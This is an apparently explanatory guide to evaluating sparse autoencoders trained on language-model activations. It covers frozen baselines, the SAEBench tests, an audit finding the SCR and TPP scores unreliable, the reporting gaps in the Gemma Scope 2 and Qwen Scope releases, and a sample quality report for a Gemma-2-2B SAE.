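1. Train the three frozen baselines alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings. The frozen decoder starts from random directions with the covariance of real activations, and the other two baselines start from evenly spread ones.
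2. Run the SAE and all three baselines through the same tests that support the claim.
3. Repeat with several seeds if possible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Read the gap on each test separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

The starting values in step 1 generally gave each baseline its best results, so they make the comparison harder for the new design.

Step 4 matters because the gaps differ a lot between tests, and a single verdict would hide those differences. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE beat the best frozen baseline by 0.03 in probing with one latent and by 0.05 with five (0.849 against 0.797), but it had no lead in causal editing.

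It also helps to print every baseline's full row of scores, since no single baseline did best on every test.

In 2024, Gurnee asked researchers to report the KL divergence caused by the SAE's reconstruction next to the KL divergence caused by random noise of the same size as the reconstruction error.

The request still makes sense, but the noise should resemble real activations instead of being isotropic. A report should name the kind of noise it used and give both the average and the spread across tokens.

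### What SAEBench measures

Most scores other than reconstruction come from SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues designed its tests to take no more than an hour or two per SAE. The tests cover four areas:

- Reconstruction, measured by loss recovered relative to zero ablation.
- Interpretability, measured by the automated test described earlier.
- Concept detection, which includes sparse probing with one to five latents and a test for feature absorption.
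- Disentanglement, or whether separate concepts have separate latents.

Causal editing, which SAEBench calls RAVEL, is one test of disentanglement. Another is unlearning, in which researchers suppress latents that fire mainly on biology texts and check whether the model fails biology questions but still answers others correctly.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is a man. The classifier can use gender to guess the profession. Researchers remove the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.

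Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each profession. Researchers remove the latents that matter most to one classifier, then measure how much more accuracy that classifier loses than the others.

Karvonen and colleagues advise training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. Many scores depend on sparsity, so one SAE can score higher than another just because more of its latents are active. The upper limit may be too low, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate an L0 of 200 or more for the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

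### An audit of the benchmark

Scores meant to replace variance explained need checking too. In May 2026, Chanin published a three-part audit of six tests from SAEBench, including sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that SAEBench added after its original publication.

To measure noise, Chanin first ran every test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any spread in the scores came from the test itself. For sae-probes with five latents, the standard deviation was 0.002 and the mean accuracy was 0.800. For TPP with ten latents removed, the standard deviation was 0.010 and the mean was only 0.025.

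These figures give a minimum difference for comparing two SAEs after one run each. At the 5% significance level it is about

$$|\Delta|^* \approx 3.93\,s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs. The minimum is 0.008 for sae-probes with five latents, 0.035 for the older sparse probing test with one latent, and 0.086 for SCR with 500 latents removed. Korznikov and colleagues used the older test, so after a single run their gap of 0.03 on one latent would have been within the noise.

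For the second part, Chanin saved SAEs at many points during training. A useful score should improve as training goes on and separate SAEs that differ in quality. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP both fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With the standard ten removed, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. On several others, including SCR and TPP with ten latents removed, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trained each variant once would have chosen one more or less at random using those scores.

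The third part used artificial data with known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and checked whether the scores rose with dictionary accuracy, measured by MCC. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a test's scores ranked the SAEs in the same order as MCC.

| Test | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, mixed tasks | 1 | +0.55 |
| Sparse probing, mixed tasks | 16 | +0.82 |
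| TPP | 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

A control undermines TPP's apparent improvement with 500 latents removed. Chanin repeated the test on features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn. A valid score should show no correlation on these features, but the correlation was even higher, at +0.71.

SCR with ten latents removed did fairly well on this dataset, but its correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often the features occurred or how much their strengths varied. It also ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

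The most reliable test was sae-probes. It covers 113 classification tasks, compared with five datasets in the older version, and uses cross-validation to set each classifier's regularisation strength. The artificial tasks imitated sparse probing in general, so they are only indirect evidence that sae-probes is reliable.

Its main remaining weakness is that it struggles to separate variants of the same design. Probing scores can also reach their ceiling too early. On the artificial data, classifiers with 16 latents were more than 99% accurate on single features for almost every SAE, even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

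A second weakness shows up in a test of two broken copies of a Gemma Scope SAE. In one copy, Chanin shuffled the decoder so that each latent added another latent's direction. The other had random weights and a threshold tuned to give the same L0. These scores come from a reduced set of tests:

| Test | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
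| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder doesn't affect sparse probing or automated interpretability, because both use only the encoder. The random weights also scored high enough on sae-probes that a reader might mistake them for a weak but meaningful SAE, as Chanin warns.

### What recent releases state

Two large collections of SAEs show how far current practice is from the full list. One is Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues describe in a technical paper. For the other, *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAEs for seven Qwen models, and the last column below covers its account of the SAE training.

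| Item | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Pooled and centred | None |
| Test tokens | 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, without special tokens | None |
| Normalisation or exclusions | Divides by a fixed number in training, then undoes it | Removes extremely long activations, with no stated cutoff |
| Variance explained outside PC1 | None | None |
| L0 | Given | 50 or 100 |
| Firing rates | Full distribution | Only that very few latents never fire |
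| Splice cost | In raw units | None |
| Noise or frozen baselines | None | None |
| Extra training seeds | For one width and L0 in some sets | None |

Gemma Scope 2 reports about half the items on the list. Its firing rates are especially useful, because McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on frequent latents and showed that none fired on more than 10% of tokens. They also say researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality. Its most important omission is the score outside PC1, since Delisle and Tan found that the usual score understates these SAEs' content error by a factor of about two.

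Qwen Scope doesn't state its cutoff for extreme activations, so nobody outside the team knows exactly which activations the SAEs were supposed to handle. This makes even a new measurement hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues say the extreme activations were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. They focus mostly on applications, which are a different kind of evidence.

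People who download an SAE may see little about its quality. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b*, a catalogue page for one set of Qwen SAEs, lists each SAE's layer and number of latents but no quality scores. Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* recommends a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks.

### A sample report

The example below describes an SAE for a Gemma 2 model from the first Gemma Scope collection (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Gemma Scope*, 2024). The losses and KL divergence come from Neuronpedia, and the L0 and benchmark scores come from Chanin. Both sources describe an SAE with the same model, layer and width, but Gemma Scope offers several sparsity levels at that width, so a real report would have to confirm that both sets of figures come from the same SAE.

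"To compute" marks a figure that anyone could calculate from the published weights. "Never measured" marks a test with no known published result for this SAE.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| SAE | JumpReLU, 16,384 latents, residual stream, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B |
| Variance explained, total and outside PC1 | To compute, with the pooled formula on stated tokens |
| L0 | 124.7 |
| Spread of firing rates | To compute |
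| Loss (original, spliced, activation removed) | 2.94, 3.05 and 12.44 nats |
| Splice cost | 0.11 nats |
| KL divergence | 0.10 nats |
| Loss recovered | 0.99, where 0 means the activation removed |
| KL divergence from realistic noise of equal size | Never measured |
| PCA and clustering on the same tokens | Never measured |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 ± 0.001 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.806 ± 0.001 |
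| Automated interpretability | 0.820 ± 0.003 |
| Causal editing | 0.696 ± 0.003 |
| Shuffled decoder and random weights | Measured, as in the table of broken copies |
| Frozen baselines | Never measured |
| Second training seed | Never measured |
| Steps of the model's computation | No claim |

The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs of each test on the same SAE. They don't include variation from retraining the SAE. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in this collection started from the same seed, so the collection can't be used to measure that variation.

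The entries support the claims that splicing in the reconstruction does little damage on average to the model's predictions, that some latents detect known concepts, and that the decoder's directions work much better for editing facts than shuffled ones. They don't establish that a second training run would find the same latents, or that freely learned directions work better than frozen ones.

### Matching the evidence to the use

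Few users need every item. For someone who labels latents, the most relevant evidence is how well the labels predict firing on new text, compared with labels for a frozen baseline and for an untrained network, because a label is a claim about when a latent fires. Firing rates matter too, since latents that fire often tend to be harder to describe. If the label is meant to name something in the model and not just in one SAE, the latent should also reappear when the SAE is retrained. The increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction is spliced in matters much less for this use.

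Steering requires a correct decoder direction, so testing only the encoder is not enough. A report should state the effect of the intervention itself, compared with the effects of a random direction of the same length and of simpler methods. Chanin cites work by Wu and colleagues in which steering with SAEs did worse than prompting and worse than steering with the average difference between two sets of activations.

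Deng and colleagues steered a Qwen model that had mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. They found a strongly active latent for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese while keeping the intended English answer. This is direct evidence that the latent is useful for steering, and a high variance explained for the whole dictionary would add little to it.

Tracing circuits requires the most evidence. A researcher needs the increase in the model's loss when reconstructions replace every relevant layer at once, the share of the graph that depends on error nodes, and interventions in the original model that could prove the proposed steps wrong. It also helps to drop latents aligned with the first principal component from any importance ranking and to repeat the trace with an SAE trained from another seed.

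A monitor for dangerous behaviour has to work on rare cases, which barely affect an average score. The report should therefore give missed cases and false alarms on new text for the specific latents the monitor uses. It should also compare these results with those of a plain classifier trained on the raw activations, since Chanin cites experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues in which such classifiers beat SAE latents even with scarce data or noisy labels. Because a monitor runs on every token, a score that leaves out first tokens or very long activations may not apply to it.

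### Costs and the case for keeping reconstruction

Training takes the most compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, to train each SAE on 500 million tokens. Adding the three frozen baselines raises the total to 48 GPU-hours. Using three seeds for the SAE and each baseline raises it to 144, for only one layer at one sparsity level.

Training three baselines for each SAE is practical for a paper that proposes a new SAE design, but much less so for a large release. Qwen Scope has 544 SAEs because it covers every layer of seven models at two settings, so it would need 1,632 more training runs. A reasonable compromise is to train the baselines on one middle layer for each of the 14 combinations of model and setting, which takes 42 runs.

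Outsiders can't easily do this for the developers, because the protocol requires identical training data and Deng and colleagues used Qwen's in-house data. Developers may have little interest in doing it themselves. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority. Outsiders can still use Chanin's shuffled and random copies, which need no training, although these are easier to beat than a trained baseline.

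Most of the other items take little time to compute. Delisle and Tan report that their evaluations of PCA baselines and of the model's loss on reconstructions took between 2 and 28 minutes per model. Computing time is therefore no excuse for leaving out the score without PC1 or the raw increase in loss when reconstructions are spliced into the model.

A report should still include reconstruction as a minimum requirement. In Chanin's audit, no other score separated SAEs as clearly and consistently as MSE, and four of the seven scores that could distinguish the Matryoshka variants measured reconstruction. Reconstruction also catches failures that other tests miss. For example, shuffling the decoder left the probing and interpretability scores unchanged, but it would greatly reduce variance explained.

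The experiments on artificial data showed that a steady reconstruction score can still consistently favour the wrong dictionary. Reconstruction therefore works better for rejecting SAEs than for ranking them. An SAE that can't beat PCA and its own frozen baselines at the same L0 should be rejected, even if its latents are readable. Among the SAEs that pass, an extra point or two of variance explained is a poor reason to choose one over another.
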